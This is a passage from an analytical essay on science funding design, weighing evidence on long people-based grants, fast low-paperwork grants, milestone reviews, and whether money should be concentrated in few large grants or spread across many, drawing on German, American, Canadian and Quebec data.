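Evidence of actual behavior comes from Germany's Leibniz Prize, which gives elite scientists money for whatever research they like. In 2007 the prize grew from €1.55 million over five years to €2.5 million over seven. *Truly Legendary Freedom* (Wilhelm 2019), a preliminary draft, compared how publications changed after the prize for 36 post-reform winners and for earlier winners. Relative to the earlier winners, the later ones published about six fewer papers a year but more than doubled their output in the top 1% of journals. The novelty of their work, measured by unusual pairs of cited journals, did not clearly change.

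Wilhelm used inflation to try to separate the effect of money from that of time. The prize had stayed at the same nominal amount since 1986, so the earliest winners had almost as much purchasing power as those after the reform, but two years less to use it. Comparing these two groups isolates the effect of length. The effect of the amount can be isolated by comparing the earliest winners with those of 2000 to 2006, who also had five years but less purchasing power. Both differences were small and often statistically insignificant, and only the combination of more money and more time had a clear effect.

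The test of length has the same problem as the survey experiments, since spreading the same sum over seven years instead of five cuts the annual budget by 29%. The separate estimates are also weak, because there were so few winners after the reform and some of the groups are up to two decades apart. But the two studies are reasonably consistent. Extra years seem to help more when there is money to fund the work, and in Germany they led to papers in better journals but not to more novel papers.

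### Flexible grants at NIH

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award supports individual scientists with highly innovative approaches. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) used citation data and expert reviews to compare the winners of 2004 to 2006 with several other groups. The winners did as well as or better than similar R01 holders and finalists who had missed the award. Their work also had at least as much impact as random sets of R01 grants with about the same total cost, so money alone is less likely to explain the results. HHMI investigators did as well as or better than the Pioneers on every measure, which could reflect HHMI's terms or just the people it chooses.

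The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, has applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its MIRA grant, launched in 2015, supports a scientist's whole research program. It lasts five years, while most of the institute's R01s last four, and holders must give up their other NIGMS grants. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* reports a promise that the institute will generally adjust a grant's budget at renewal rather than end the grant.

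That promise is important because a MIRA puts all of a laboratory's NIGMS money into one grant. A laboratory with two R01s, each with an independent 45% chance of renewal, has a 30% chance of losing both. With a single grant at the same odds, it would have a 55% chance of losing everything. In 2021 the institute renewed 86% of MIRAs and 45% of R01s, according to NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022). The gap is partly because the established scientists up for renewal had joined when MIRA accepted only people with two R01s or one unusually large one.

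Myers and Tham estimate that MIRA originally offered about 30% more time for 10 to 20% less money. By their formula, the average professor would give up only about 8% of the money for that much extra time. Yet Randolph (2026) reports in *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* that by 2025 more than 70% of the institute's grantees in this category had a MIRA. Scientists may have valued the freedom and the better chance of renewal, which the formula leaves out. They may also have chosen MIRA because it was easier to get, since in 2021 established scientists had a 61% chance of winning a first MIRA, compared with a 45% chance of renewing an R01.

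The results so far concern productivity. Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, reports that established MIRA holders published more papers a year than matched R01 holders and applied for fewer grants elsewhere in NIH. Early-career scientists from the first MIRA cohorts also published more, but those from later cohorts did not. Matching may have missed differences between the groups, and publishing more papers does not show that scientists took more risks. The best test would compare how novel the same scientists' work was, and how widely their citations were spread, before and after they switched to MIRA. This test will get harder as MIRA spreads, because fewer scientists will still be on R01s and they will be less typical. NIGMS planned to release a fuller report on outcomes later in 2026.

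### Could milestones replace long grants?

If scientists mainly need confidence that support will continue, a series of short grants might provide it. Ricón argues on Nintil that reviewers can assess nearly any long project while it is in progress. The Human Genome Project took over a decade but produced results throughout, and the Apollo program was demonstrating rockets in less than two years. Even in exploratory research, experts can judge from a year of failed attempts whether the scientist is searching sensibly. A funder that checks progress can also move money away from dead ends sooner. Manso's model supports the case for long commitments, but it leaves out this kind of review because its funder sees only whether the work succeeded.

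Some arithmetic supports Ricón. If the chance of renewal stays the same each time, then

expected years of support = years per grant / (1 − chance of renewal)

The length of a grant is a poor guide to a scientist's security unless one also knows the odds of renewal. A seven-year grant with a 45% chance of renewal each time provides 12.7 years of funding on average, while a one-year grant with a 95% chance provides 20.

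The main objection is that frequent reviews could bring back the caution that long grants are meant to prevent. Suppose a safe project has a 95% chance of passing each annual review and a risky one has a 90% chance. After five reviews, the safe project has a 77% chance of still being funded and the risky one has a 59% chance, so the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 18. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH renewed riskier grants at lower rates, and milestone reviewers may also favor safer projects.

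Milestones also limit freedom. A scientist who may change direction at any time can't promise what she will have finished by the second year. If she is held to such a promise, her grant becomes something like a project grant. Ricón illustrates part of this problem with a researcher who needs five years to build a cheaper tool for measuring chemical marks on DNA, and five more to use it for something important. The tool alone won't impress a new panel, so the researcher may choose a less ambitious project that fits into one grant. Ricón's solution is to approve the whole plan at the start and guarantee the second stage if the first one delivers. That would work well for research that a scientist can plan ten years ahead, but someone who is still looking for a good problem would need reviewers who judge the quality of the search, and would have to trust them to do so. Ricón found hardly any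 evidence on whether short, long or milestone-based grants work best.

Grants of any length will do little for scientists who could lose their jobs before their work produces results. Universities can offer more security through permanent posts and steady internal research budgets, known as block funding. Wilhelm notes that Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) surveyed scientists in Japan to see how the novelty of research varied between block and competitive funding. Such a relationship is hard to interpret because, as Azoulay and Greenblatt point out, scientists may keep risky ideas away from funders they expect to be cautious and pay for them with other money. Block-funded projects would then look more novel even if the type of funding had no effect on which projects scientists pursued.

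### Who wins when the record counts most

A funder that supports people rather than projects has to judge the people, usually by their past work. The experience of Canada's main health research funder, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), shows that this can change the mix of winners. In 2011 a review panel advised CIHR to consider larger and longer grants for leading scientists, and in 2014 CIHR launched Foundation Grants. CIHR's *Foundation Grant* results show 28 awards in the last round, averaging $2.9 million over seven years. Applicants first had to pass a stage in which their caliber made up 75% of the score.

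The table is based on CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* and compares several groups' shares of applicants and winners. The Foundation Grant figures for women are from before CIHR began correcting for the gap.

| Group | Foundation applicants | Foundation winners | Project grant applicants | Project grant winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.8 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
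| Outside the U15, a group of large research universities | 9.7 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Biomedical research | 60.3 | 69.9 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Clinical research | 18.5 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 16.4 |

These figures imply that Foundation applicants from the large universities were five times as likely to win as the others, compared with 1.3 times for project grants. Older applicants also did disproportionately well. Women did worse than men in the stage that judged the applicant, but not in the later stage that judged the research program. These differences don't prove that reviewers were biased, since the groups' records may have differed. But a record partly reflects the money and staff a scientist has had, so rewarding it tends to favor people who are already well funded.

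The range of research narrowed too. Across CIHR's four broad areas of health research, the effective number of areas fell from 2.38 among Foundation applicants to 1.93 among winners. For project grants it fell only from 2.15 to 2.06. Four areas are a very coarse measure of topic diversity, and the winners may have explored more within their areas, but the narrowing is still a loss to weigh against any gain in risk-taking.

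CIHR decided to end the program in 2019, five years after the first competition and before any seven-year grant could have finished. It said the program had also failed to reduce reviewers' workload. CIHR's *Operating Support Program Evaluation* (2023) examined the design of Foundation Grants but had little data on what they achieved. Canada's experience therefore shows who wins such grants, but not whether the winners took more risks.

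NIGMS tries to avoid the same outcome by reviewing early-career MIRA applicants separately, according to ASCB's *MIRA at three years*. In one early round, NIGMS funded 30% of the men and 24% of the women who applied. With only 93 awards, that gap could easily be due to chance.

However, separate review doesn't create more places. If a funder supports 100 laboratories on five-year grants, about 20 come up for renewal each year. At a renewal rate of 45%, 11 places open up for other scientists, but at 86%, fewer than three do. Unless the budget grows, giving current grant holders more security makes other scientists wait longer.

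## Fast grants with little paperwork

Funders can save scientists time by making grants longer, so that scientists apply less often, and by making each application shorter. IFP, an American science policy think tank, notes that researchers report spending up to 44% of their time writing grants and reporting on them. In 2020 a privately funded scheme called Fast Grants used an application that took half an hour and made its first decisions in two days. By then NSF had been making small, quick grants for 30 years, and its experience is better evidence of how such schemes work outside an emergency.

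### How Fast Grants worked

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many scientists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect existing grants to study the virus. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen decided to fund such work themselves. According to *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023), their donors included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Some donors gave a million dollars or more without ever speaking to the founders.

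Only scientists who ran their own research groups and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. The project also had to be able to help within six months, according to the University of Guelph's *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. The first winners heard within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks, whereas the NIH usually takes 200 to 600 days to decide. Jonathan Maguire, a pediatrician at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April 2020, was approved on 16 April and had the money on 20 April, as Borthwick (2022) reports in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*.

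Cowen, Collison and their co-founder, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, describe the scheme in *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, published by the venture capital firm a16z. They expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 within a week and more than 6,000 in all. Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories, judged them. At least three reviewers read each winning proposal, but they did not have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought "very much worth funding", which is close to the idea behind a golden ticket. They funded about 4% of applications, making more than 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000. The grants totaled over $50 million, an average of roughly $190,000. Winners had to post their papers publicly and send a one-paragraph update each month, and they could change their plans as long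 as they kept working on COVID-19.

The short form saved applicants a lot of time. At half an hour each, 6,000 applications took 3,000 hours, or about 12 hours for every grant made. If each had taken the 116 hours that astronomers reported for an average proposal, applicants would have spent about 2,700 hours per grant, well over a year of full-time work. The actual saving was smaller, because many of these scientists would never have written a long application. The founders estimate that each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which comes to four to eight minutes per application for all the reviewers combined.

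Some of the grants had clear results. A team at Yale showed that saliva tests could detect the virus as well as nasal swabs did. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest grant, helped lead a trial in which a common antidepressant reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. But very few of the American drug trials that Fast Grants supported took place, mainly because university ethics boards and similar offices were slow to approve them.

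The founders write that they picked "the most obvious bets" and that having a way to fund them was unusual. They do not claim to have found daring ideas that others missed.

### What the winners said

The founders later surveyed grant recipients. They report in their a16z account that 32% of respondents said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. They do not give the number of respondents or the response rate.

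These answers cannot establish what the grants achieved, because there is no comparison group. Winners can only guess what they would have done without the money, and they have reason to be generous to a funder that helped them. Suppose 64 of 100 winners say their project depended on the grant, but 50 of 100 equally good applicants who lost did their projects anyway. The grants would then have made the difference for at most 50 of the winners' projects. The founders think it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, in which case some projects in the 64% would have been delayed without the grant rather than cancelled.

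Maguire and another Canadian recipient, John Bell, later won public grants for related work, but that doesn't settle the question either. Fast Grants may have given them the early data they needed, or their research may have been good enough to win public money anyway. Bell told Borthwick that his team could not have used its cancer grants to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, which is more convincing than a survey answer because he names a specific obstacle.

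The founders could still get better evidence. Their software tracked reviewers' scores, so they could compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out, and check how many in each group completed the work they proposed, and when. They could also use blind comparisons. In Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme*, senior academics compared successful and unsuccessful two-page applications to a British social science program without knowing which were which. They then compared research from the program with research from standard grants in the same way.

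The survey also asked about science funding in general. Of those who answered, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The 78% figure concerns the rules attached to other funders' money, so it is not evidence about the effects of fast decisions or short application forms, and it does not show how much riskier the new research would be. With such freedom, 81% said they would become more ambitious and 62% said they would work outside their usual field. Only 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely, which is the closest of these answers to a measure of risk-taking.

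### NSF's exploratory grants

In 1990, NSF began letting its program officers make small grants without outside review, through a scheme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research. A scientist usually talked to a program officer and then sent a proposal of a few pages. Grants could originally be up to $200,000 over two years, though most were smaller and shorter. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, counted 4,972 awards by the end of 2006, worth $284 million, or less than $60,000 each on average. They evaluated the scheme under a contract with NSF, using interviews, citation data and a survey of more than 4,000 grantees, of whom 80% replied.

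One grant went to a scientist who suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains affects their behavior, at a time when few people thought bees were suitable for this kind of genetic research. His work helped found the field of sociogenomics. Another grant supported early work on detecting DNA with tiny pores, before any peer-reviewed paper had suggested using them to sequence DNA.

Wagner and Alexander conclude that more than 10% of the grants had transformative results, compared with about 3% expected for research in general, according to a National Academies report. They define transformative results as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry". Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, calls this definition rigorous, but it is hard to take literally, because 10% of 4,972 grants would mean about 500 new fields in 16 years from one small scheme.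 Wagner and Alexander had expected "significant" outcomes from about 10% of projects and "spectacular" ones from about 1%, and their finding is more believable as a count of significant outcomes. They describe five successes in detail, chosen from projects that the scientists or NSF staff had already called transformative, but do not explain how they classified the rest.

The evaluation also had no control group, so nobody knows how many ordinary NSF grants would have passed the same test. The grants may not have been much riskier than ordinary ones, since only a quarter of grantees said that a panel's likely reaction to a risky, new or controversial idea was an "extremely important" reason for applying. The evaluation is good evidence that program officers can find some excellent projects without a panel, but it can't show that they find more than a panel would.

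### Why NSF staff held back

NSF allowed its staff to spend up to 5% of their funds on the scheme, but a 2001 review found that they had used about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suggest that NSF may not have rewarded staff for taking risks. This is plausible, since a program officer who approves a grant alone can't share the blame with a panel if the project fails. Their argument from the scheme's high success rate is weaker. They take the rate as a sign that staff avoided risky projects, but also as some support for the idea that panels had been too cautious. Both could be true, but the success rate can't establish either without a comparison.

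In 2009, NSF replaced the scheme with two others. EAGER pays for early work on untested ideas, and RAPID pays for urgent research, such as collecting data after a disaster. According to Lang, NSF's director urged program officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. Together they received 0.9% of NSF's money in 2011 and 1.4% in 2016, according to its *FY 2016 Report on the NSF’s Merit Review Process* (2017). Lang reports that their share stayed below 3% even in 2020, when the number of RAPID awards jumped from 142 to 869 (Iacono and Rissi, *Merit Review Digest*, 2021).

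A shortage of proposals explains part of the underuse. Between 2011 and 2016, EAGER proposals rose from 360 to 765 and the share funded fell from 95% to 68%, so staff were rejecting many more projects. But even funding every EAGER and RAPID proposal in 2016 at the average grant size would have used only about 2% of NSF's budget. To reach 5%, program officers would have had to encourage far more scientists to apply. Lang proposes hiring program managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants, which would give them a reason to look for projects to fund.

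NSF raised the maximum RAPID grant to $300,000 and the maximum EAGER grant to $400,000 in December 2025, according to its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). *NSF Evaluations and Studies*, the agency's list of its own research, includes no evaluation of either scheme.

### Separating speed, light review and small size

Most of these schemes change several things at once, so their results can't show which change mattered. IFP has suggested that a metascience unit at NSF compare fast grants with the standard timeline. A better trial would keep grant size constant and randomly assign proposals to a fast or slow decision, and to staff or outside reviewers. Comparing the four groups would show whether any difference came from speed, the kind of review or the combination.

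The pandemic offers the best evidence so far that funding can be fast without light review. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) found that NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May 2020 and NIH's in September, though NIH spent about ten times as much over the year. IFP attributes NSF's speed largely to its freedom to skip outside review. But RADx-Tech, an NIH program to expand testing, used outside reviewers and still took only 35 days on average to fund successful applicants. Fast Grants also used outside scientists as reviewers. Outside review can be quick if reviewers make time for it, but RADx-Tech relied on experts who worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, which few would do in a normal year.

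Whether speed is worth a less careful choice depends on how quickly research loses value while it waits. If a project's value falls by a fraction *d* each month, then

value after a delay = initial value × (1 − *d*)<sup>months</sup>

Suppose a careful nine-month review picks projects worth 8 on average, and an almost immediate one picks projects worth 6. If projects lose 1% of their value for each month of delay, those picked by the careful review are still worth 7.3 when it ends, so the careful review is better. If they lose 5% a month, as they might in an epidemic, they are worth only 5.0, and the fast review is better. The two are equal at a loss of about 3% a month. Most basic research probably loses value more slowly than that, so success in a pandemic is weak evidence for two-day decisions in ordinary times. The founders of Fast Grants agree that 48 hours is not always best, but they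 think other funders could be much faster.

The main danger of light review is that a reviewer with a few minutes and a short form may rely on the applicant's name or university instead of evidence. Fast Grants did not formally score an applicant's institution, and its founders had hoped to find good work outside the most prestigious ones. Yet a large fraction of the grants went to people at top-twenty institutions, which may reflect who applied or how good the projects were. NSF's scheme had a different weakness. Most of its grants began with a conversation with a program officer, and in 2005, 76% of proposals to it won, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals. A scientist who knew a program officer therefore had a large advantage over one who did not think to call. ARPA-E can at least check its staff's choices against outside reviews.

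It is also unclear how many mistakes quick review causes. The founders of Fast Grants doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions. They could test this by giving new reviewers a random sample of old applications and several hours to assess each one. IFP argues that weak projects matter little in a crisis, because a few big successes account for most of the benefit. That is reasonable as long as quick review doesn't also reject projects that would have become big successes.

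NSF may soon have more evidence on how light review works for full-sized grants. NSF's *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (2023) reports that about 98% of proposals in 2021 had outside reviewers, and that those reviewed only by a panel had nearly four on average. Since December 2025, an ordinary proposal has needed only two reviews, and NSF's own staff can write at least one of them. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff, attributes the change to a reduced workforce and a backlog from a government shutdown, reasons that have little to do with risk-taking.

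Small grants limit the money lost when a project fails, and failed projects can still produce useful results. Researchers in Austria's 1000 Ideas program told Vingre that they had published new methods and unexpected findings from projects that did not work out as planned. A small grant can also pay for the early data that panels demand. About two-thirds of the grantees in NSF's exploratory scheme had based a regular proposal on their results or planned to, and 73% of those known to have applied won. That rate is far above NSF's usual one, although the scientists may have been better than average. If the data did help, small grants could get unusual ideas past a cautious panel. But the panel still has to judge those ideas, and some cannot produce convincing data in a year or two.

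Lang runs the Experiment Foundation, a charity that makes small grants to projects chosen by "science angels", most of whom are scientists. It made 250 grants in about three years, most of them under $10,000, with one half-time employee. This shows that such grants take little staff time to administer, but Lang does not report what the funded projects found, and his essay is also an appeal for donations. Impetus Grants, which launched in 2021 with a model similar to that of Fast Grants, supports research on aging that is "unlikely to be funded anywhere else". Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many efforts to improve science are well intentioned but lack good evidence of whether they worked.

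Small, short grants cannot support a career. NSF's exploratory grants were usually too brief for scientists to recruit and train students, so they worked best for people who already had a laboratory and a salary, such as mid-career researchers changing direction. Collison and Hsu also seem to have recognized the limits of fast grants. In 2021 they helped launch the Arc Institute, which has $650 million in pledges and gives biomedical researchers unrestricted funding for renewable eight-year terms.

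## Few large grants or many small ones

A funder with a fixed budget can support more scientists only by giving each of them less. Many funders have instead moved toward larger grants. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* reports that the average grant in the largest program of China's National Natural Science Foundation quadrupled between 2001 and 2020. Funding also becomes more concentrated when one scientist wins several grants. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, found that about 20% of health researchers in Quebec shared 80% of their field's grant money between 1998 and 2012.

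Critics of concentrating money in a few large grants claim that spreading it out would produce more research per dollar and widen the range of topics. Researchers have tested the first claim far more directly than the second.

### How splitting a grant can raise output

A common model of what a research group produces is

output = ability × money<sup>*b*</sup>

If *b* is below 1, returns diminish, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. With a *b* of 0.7, doubling a group's money raises its output by only 62%. Suppose a funder has $1 million and four equally able groups. If it splits the money equally, each group produces 0.25<sup>0.7</sup>, or 38%, of what it would produce with the whole million. Together, the four groups produce about 1.5 times as much as one group with all the money. If *b* were 1, splitting the money would make no difference to total output, and if *b* were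 above 1, splitting would reduce it.

Returns might diminish because a scientist's time is limited. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that scientists with large budgets have to supervise more people, coordinate bigger projects and write more proposals, which leaves them less time for research.

### The case for concentration

Fixed costs can reverse this result. Suppose each group must spend $200,000 on equipment and a technician before it can start. One group with the whole $1 million has $800,000 left for research, while four groups that split it have $50,000 left each and together produce 57% as much. The two options produce the same amount when the fixed cost is about $130,000. Groups can avoid some of this cost by sharing equipment, but a telescope or particle accelerator must be funded as a whole.

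Large differences in ability also favor concentration. Suppose one of the four groups produces twice as much as each of the others with the same money, and there are no fixed costs. In the table, an output of 1 is what any of the other three would produce with the whole million.

| Division of the money | Total output |
|---|---|
| All to the best group | 2.00 |
| Equal shares | 1.89 |
| 77% to the best group, about 8% to each of the others | 2.16 |

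The last row shows the best possible division. Even with diminishing returns, a twofold difference in ability justifies giving the best group ten times as much as each of the others. But the funder has to know which group is best. If it gave everything to one group, it would have to pick the right one about 90% of the time to beat equal shares, which is hard because panel scores are so noisy.

Supporters of concentration think funders can identify the most productive scientists in advance. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that a few scientists produce a very large share of papers, patents and citations, and that past performance predicts future performance well. The HHMI study found a similar skew even among elite biologists. Large grants can also give a group enough security to attempt ambitious work, and they leave the funder with fewer applications to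 review.

Another common argument is that a group needs a critical mass of people who can learn from each other. This argument supports grants big enough for a full laboratory, but not much bigger ones. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews studies that put critical mass at about five to eight members and finds no conclusive evidence of economies of scale.

### Evidence from Canada

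Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 scientists with grants from Canada's natural sciences and engineering council. They compared each scientist's funding over four years with the papers that followed. These are their estimates of *b*:

| Outcome | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
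| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Nearly all the estimates are below 1, but the three for total citations are too imprecise to rule out constant returns. When Fortin and Currie left out the animal biologists and chemists with the smallest grants, the estimates for papers rose to 0.98 and 1.12. Returns may therefore have been roughly constant once a scientist had more than about C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year, although they chose these cutoffs by eye.

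Fortin and Currie found that a scientist with twice as much money could expect their most-cited paper to have 58% more citations. But the expected top paper from one scientist with double the average grant had 14% fewer citations than the top paper from two scientists with an average grant each. Scientists with similar grants had very different results, and funding explained at most 28% of the variation, so a funder gained more by funding a second scientist than by doubling the first one's grant. Fortin and Currie also found that scientists whose grants grew did not increase the number of papers they published any more than scientists whose grants did not grow. Because this compares changes over time, lasting differences in ability do not affect it.

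Mongeon and colleagues studied a much larger sample, with 12,720 Quebec researchers and C$8.1 billion in grants. Their estimates of *b* range from 0.08 to 0.32, which would mean very steeply diminishing returns. These estimates are probably much too low. About a fifth of the researchers had no grants, and zero has no logarithm, so the model needs a small stand-in figure for their funding. If an unfunded researcher publishes one paper and a colleague with $100,000 publishes four, *b* is 0.12 with a stand-in of $1 and 0.30 with a stand-in of $1,000.

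The estimates also depend on a few outliers. Removing 60 of the 3,142 researchers in natural sciences and engineering raised *b* for highly cited papers from 0.24 to 1.22, which would favor concentration. The other eight estimates rose too but stayed below 1. But the outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, and the dispute is over whether to fund such people so heavily. In natural sciences and engineering, these 20 received about 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about five times as much. Many were deans or heads of department, and some may have been named on grants that other people used.

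Both studies are subject to opposing biases. Better scientists attract more money, which makes money look more productive than it is. But some research costs more per paper, which makes large grants look wasteful. Errors in the funding data also push *b* down. If 30% of the variation in recorded funding were error, a true value of 1 would appear as 0.7. Canada pays for major equipment through a separate foundation, and neither study counted the size of those grants. Their results therefore provide little evidence about fixed costs, which are one of the best arguments for concentrating funding.

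### What other studies find

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject, 19 of which compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants had no clear effect, a negative one, or a positive one that leveled off or shrank above some threshold. The other two found positive effects but did not test for diminishing returns.

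This count somewhat overstates the agreement. One of the 17 is the study of stimulus grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, which had about the same citation impact per dollar as its ordinary grants. The typical stimulus grant was worth $1.03 million and the typical ordinary one $1.87 million, so this result suggests constant rather than diminishing returns. But the stimulus proposals had worse scores, which may have hidden an advantage of smaller grants. Most of the evidence in the review also comes from North America and biomedicine and measures success mainly by papers and citations.

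Some studies had better comparison groups. Aagaard and colleagues describe one from South Africa that matched holders of generously funded research chairs with similar researchers who had none. Each additional paper from the chair holders cost 22 times as much as one from the matched researchers. A study of 12 Scandinavian centers of excellence found that the extra money helped less recognized groups more than already successful ones.

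NIH's own analyses also point to diminishing returns. In 2010, Jeremy Berg found that laboratories funded by its general medical sciences institute gained little from support above $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and that output fell above about $750,000. A later NIH analysis of almost 72,000 researchers found that citation impact rose less than proportionally with funding. Using similar measures, *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* estimates that the return on an extra dollar peaks at about $400,000 a year per investigator, so a funder could also make grants too small.

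*Case Study*, from Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, argues that NIH drew wrong conclusions from a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Such charts can mislead when there are fixed costs. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed cost of 1 and its output equals the rest of its budget, so that budgets of 2, 4 and 8 produce 1, 3 and 7. Every dollar above the fixed cost adds the same output. But the first doubling of the budget triples output and the second multiplies it by only about 2.3, so the line on the chart flattens as if returns were diminishing.

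### Does money follow ability?

The argument from ability depends on money going to the best scientists because they are the best. But early success also tends to bring further success, a pattern known as cumulative advantage, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. A first grant pays for staff and data that make the next proposal stronger, and reviewers may trust someone who has won before. This could be efficient if able scientists pull ahead and use the extra money better, but it could also turn a little early luck into a large, lasting gap between scientists.

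Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared recent PhDs who narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. There was no sign that the winners got ahead because of work the first grant had made possible. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for later grants less often.

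Since the two groups had almost the same scores at the start, this is strong evidence that some concentration comes from luck. It does not show how much, because scientists with far better scores might have pulled ahead anyway. It also suggests that encouraging narrow losers to apply again could reduce concentration without taking money from anyone. Aagaard and colleagues add that several funders with the same criteria can unintentionally concentrate money on the same people.

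### NIH's two attempts at a cap

On 2 May 2017, NIH proposed to limit how much support one investigator could hold. Each type of grant would be worth a number of points, and anyone with more than 21 would have to cut back, according to the American Thoracic Society. Three R01s would add up to 21 points. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* reports that the limit would have affected about 3% of researchers and paid for about 900 new grants. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *NIH proposes cap to balance funding distribution* reports that NIH estimated 1,600 new grants.

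Prominent scientists and universities objected. One Harvard researcher compared science to American football and said, "you want Tom Brady on the field every time." The comparison leaves out diminishing returns, since the question was whether a star's fourth grant would achieve more than someone else's first. Inside Higher Ed reported that other critics worried about the points system and the effects on team science, complex trials and training. NIH dropped the plan on 8 June. Kwon reported that its director, Francis Collins, told reporters NIH "didn't have sufficient confidence in it". NIH instead promised to redirect $210 million a year, rising to about $1.1 billion, to early- and mid-career scientists with good scores (Tabak, 2017, *Enhancing Stewardship*).

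NIH revived the idea in June 2026 with a simpler limit on the number of research project grants that one person can lead at once. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) estimates what each version would free for other scientists:

| Maximum grants per person | Money freed | Share of research project funds | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
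| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

The model from the start of this section gives a rough estimate of the benefit of spreading grants more widely. If *b* is 0.7, a scientist's fourth grant adds 4<sup>0.7</sup> − 3<sup>0.7</sup>, or 0.48 times what their first grant would produce. Giving that grant to someone who has none would therefore raise total output if the new recipient is at least half as able as the scientist who would have received it. If *b* is close to 1, as it may be for citations in Canada, the two would have to be about equally able.

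A limit on the number of grants is also easy to evade. Scientists could ask for fewer, larger grants, or put a colleague's name on a project they still control. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that about 750 of the nearly 3,300 responses suggested capping dollars instead. Of the respondents, 40% opposed the proposal, 27% supported it and 32% had mixed views, though people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, recommended a cap of three grants, according to Cobb (2026) in *Washington Update*. AAI's *Submission by the American Association of Immunologists* (2026) supports NIH's goals but objects to a rigid limit. NIH had not decided by August.

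### Small teams and disruptive work

NIH's case for a cap also relies on research about team size. The best-known study, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams' work tended to score higher, while large teams more often built on recent and popular ideas. The pattern also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it isn't just that unconventional people prefer small groups.

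The index itself may explain part of the difference. A large team has more members who may later cite its paper along with the earlier work it drew on, and each such citation lowers the paper's score. Missing references could also contribute, because they inflate the scores of older papers most, and older papers tend to have smaller teams. Comparing papers from the same year would reduce the second problem but not the first.

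Even if small teams do more disruptive work, this supports a cap only indirectly, because a scientist with five grants can write papers with one student at a time, and another with a single grant can join a consortium of hundreds. Good Science Project also argues that science needs both kinds of work. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, but Howard Florey and others spent years testing it and learning to manufacture it at scale. Of the other studies that NIH cites, one is about hierarchy within teams rather than their size. Another found that young scientists have worse career prospects in fields with large teams, but attributed this to universities that still reward individual achievement.

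### Do more recipients mean more topics?

Fortin and Currie argue that a diverse scientific community, like a genetically diverse population, is more likely to include something that will thrive in an unpredictable future. This is reasonable, but they did not measure topics. Madsen and Aagaard did in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (2020), and found that Danish money went disproportionately to a small elite of researchers and a small set of topics.

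Spreading money among more people would not necessarily spread it among more topics, even where funding is concentrated on few people and few topics. Suppose one laboratory uses four grants to study four diseases. If a funder moves three of the grants to new laboratories, the number of diseases studied could stay at four, or fall to two if all three newcomers choose the same fashionable one. Canada's large Foundation Grants went to a narrower range of health research than its project grants, but the Foundation program also gave more weight to applicants' records, so the size of the grants may not have been the reason.

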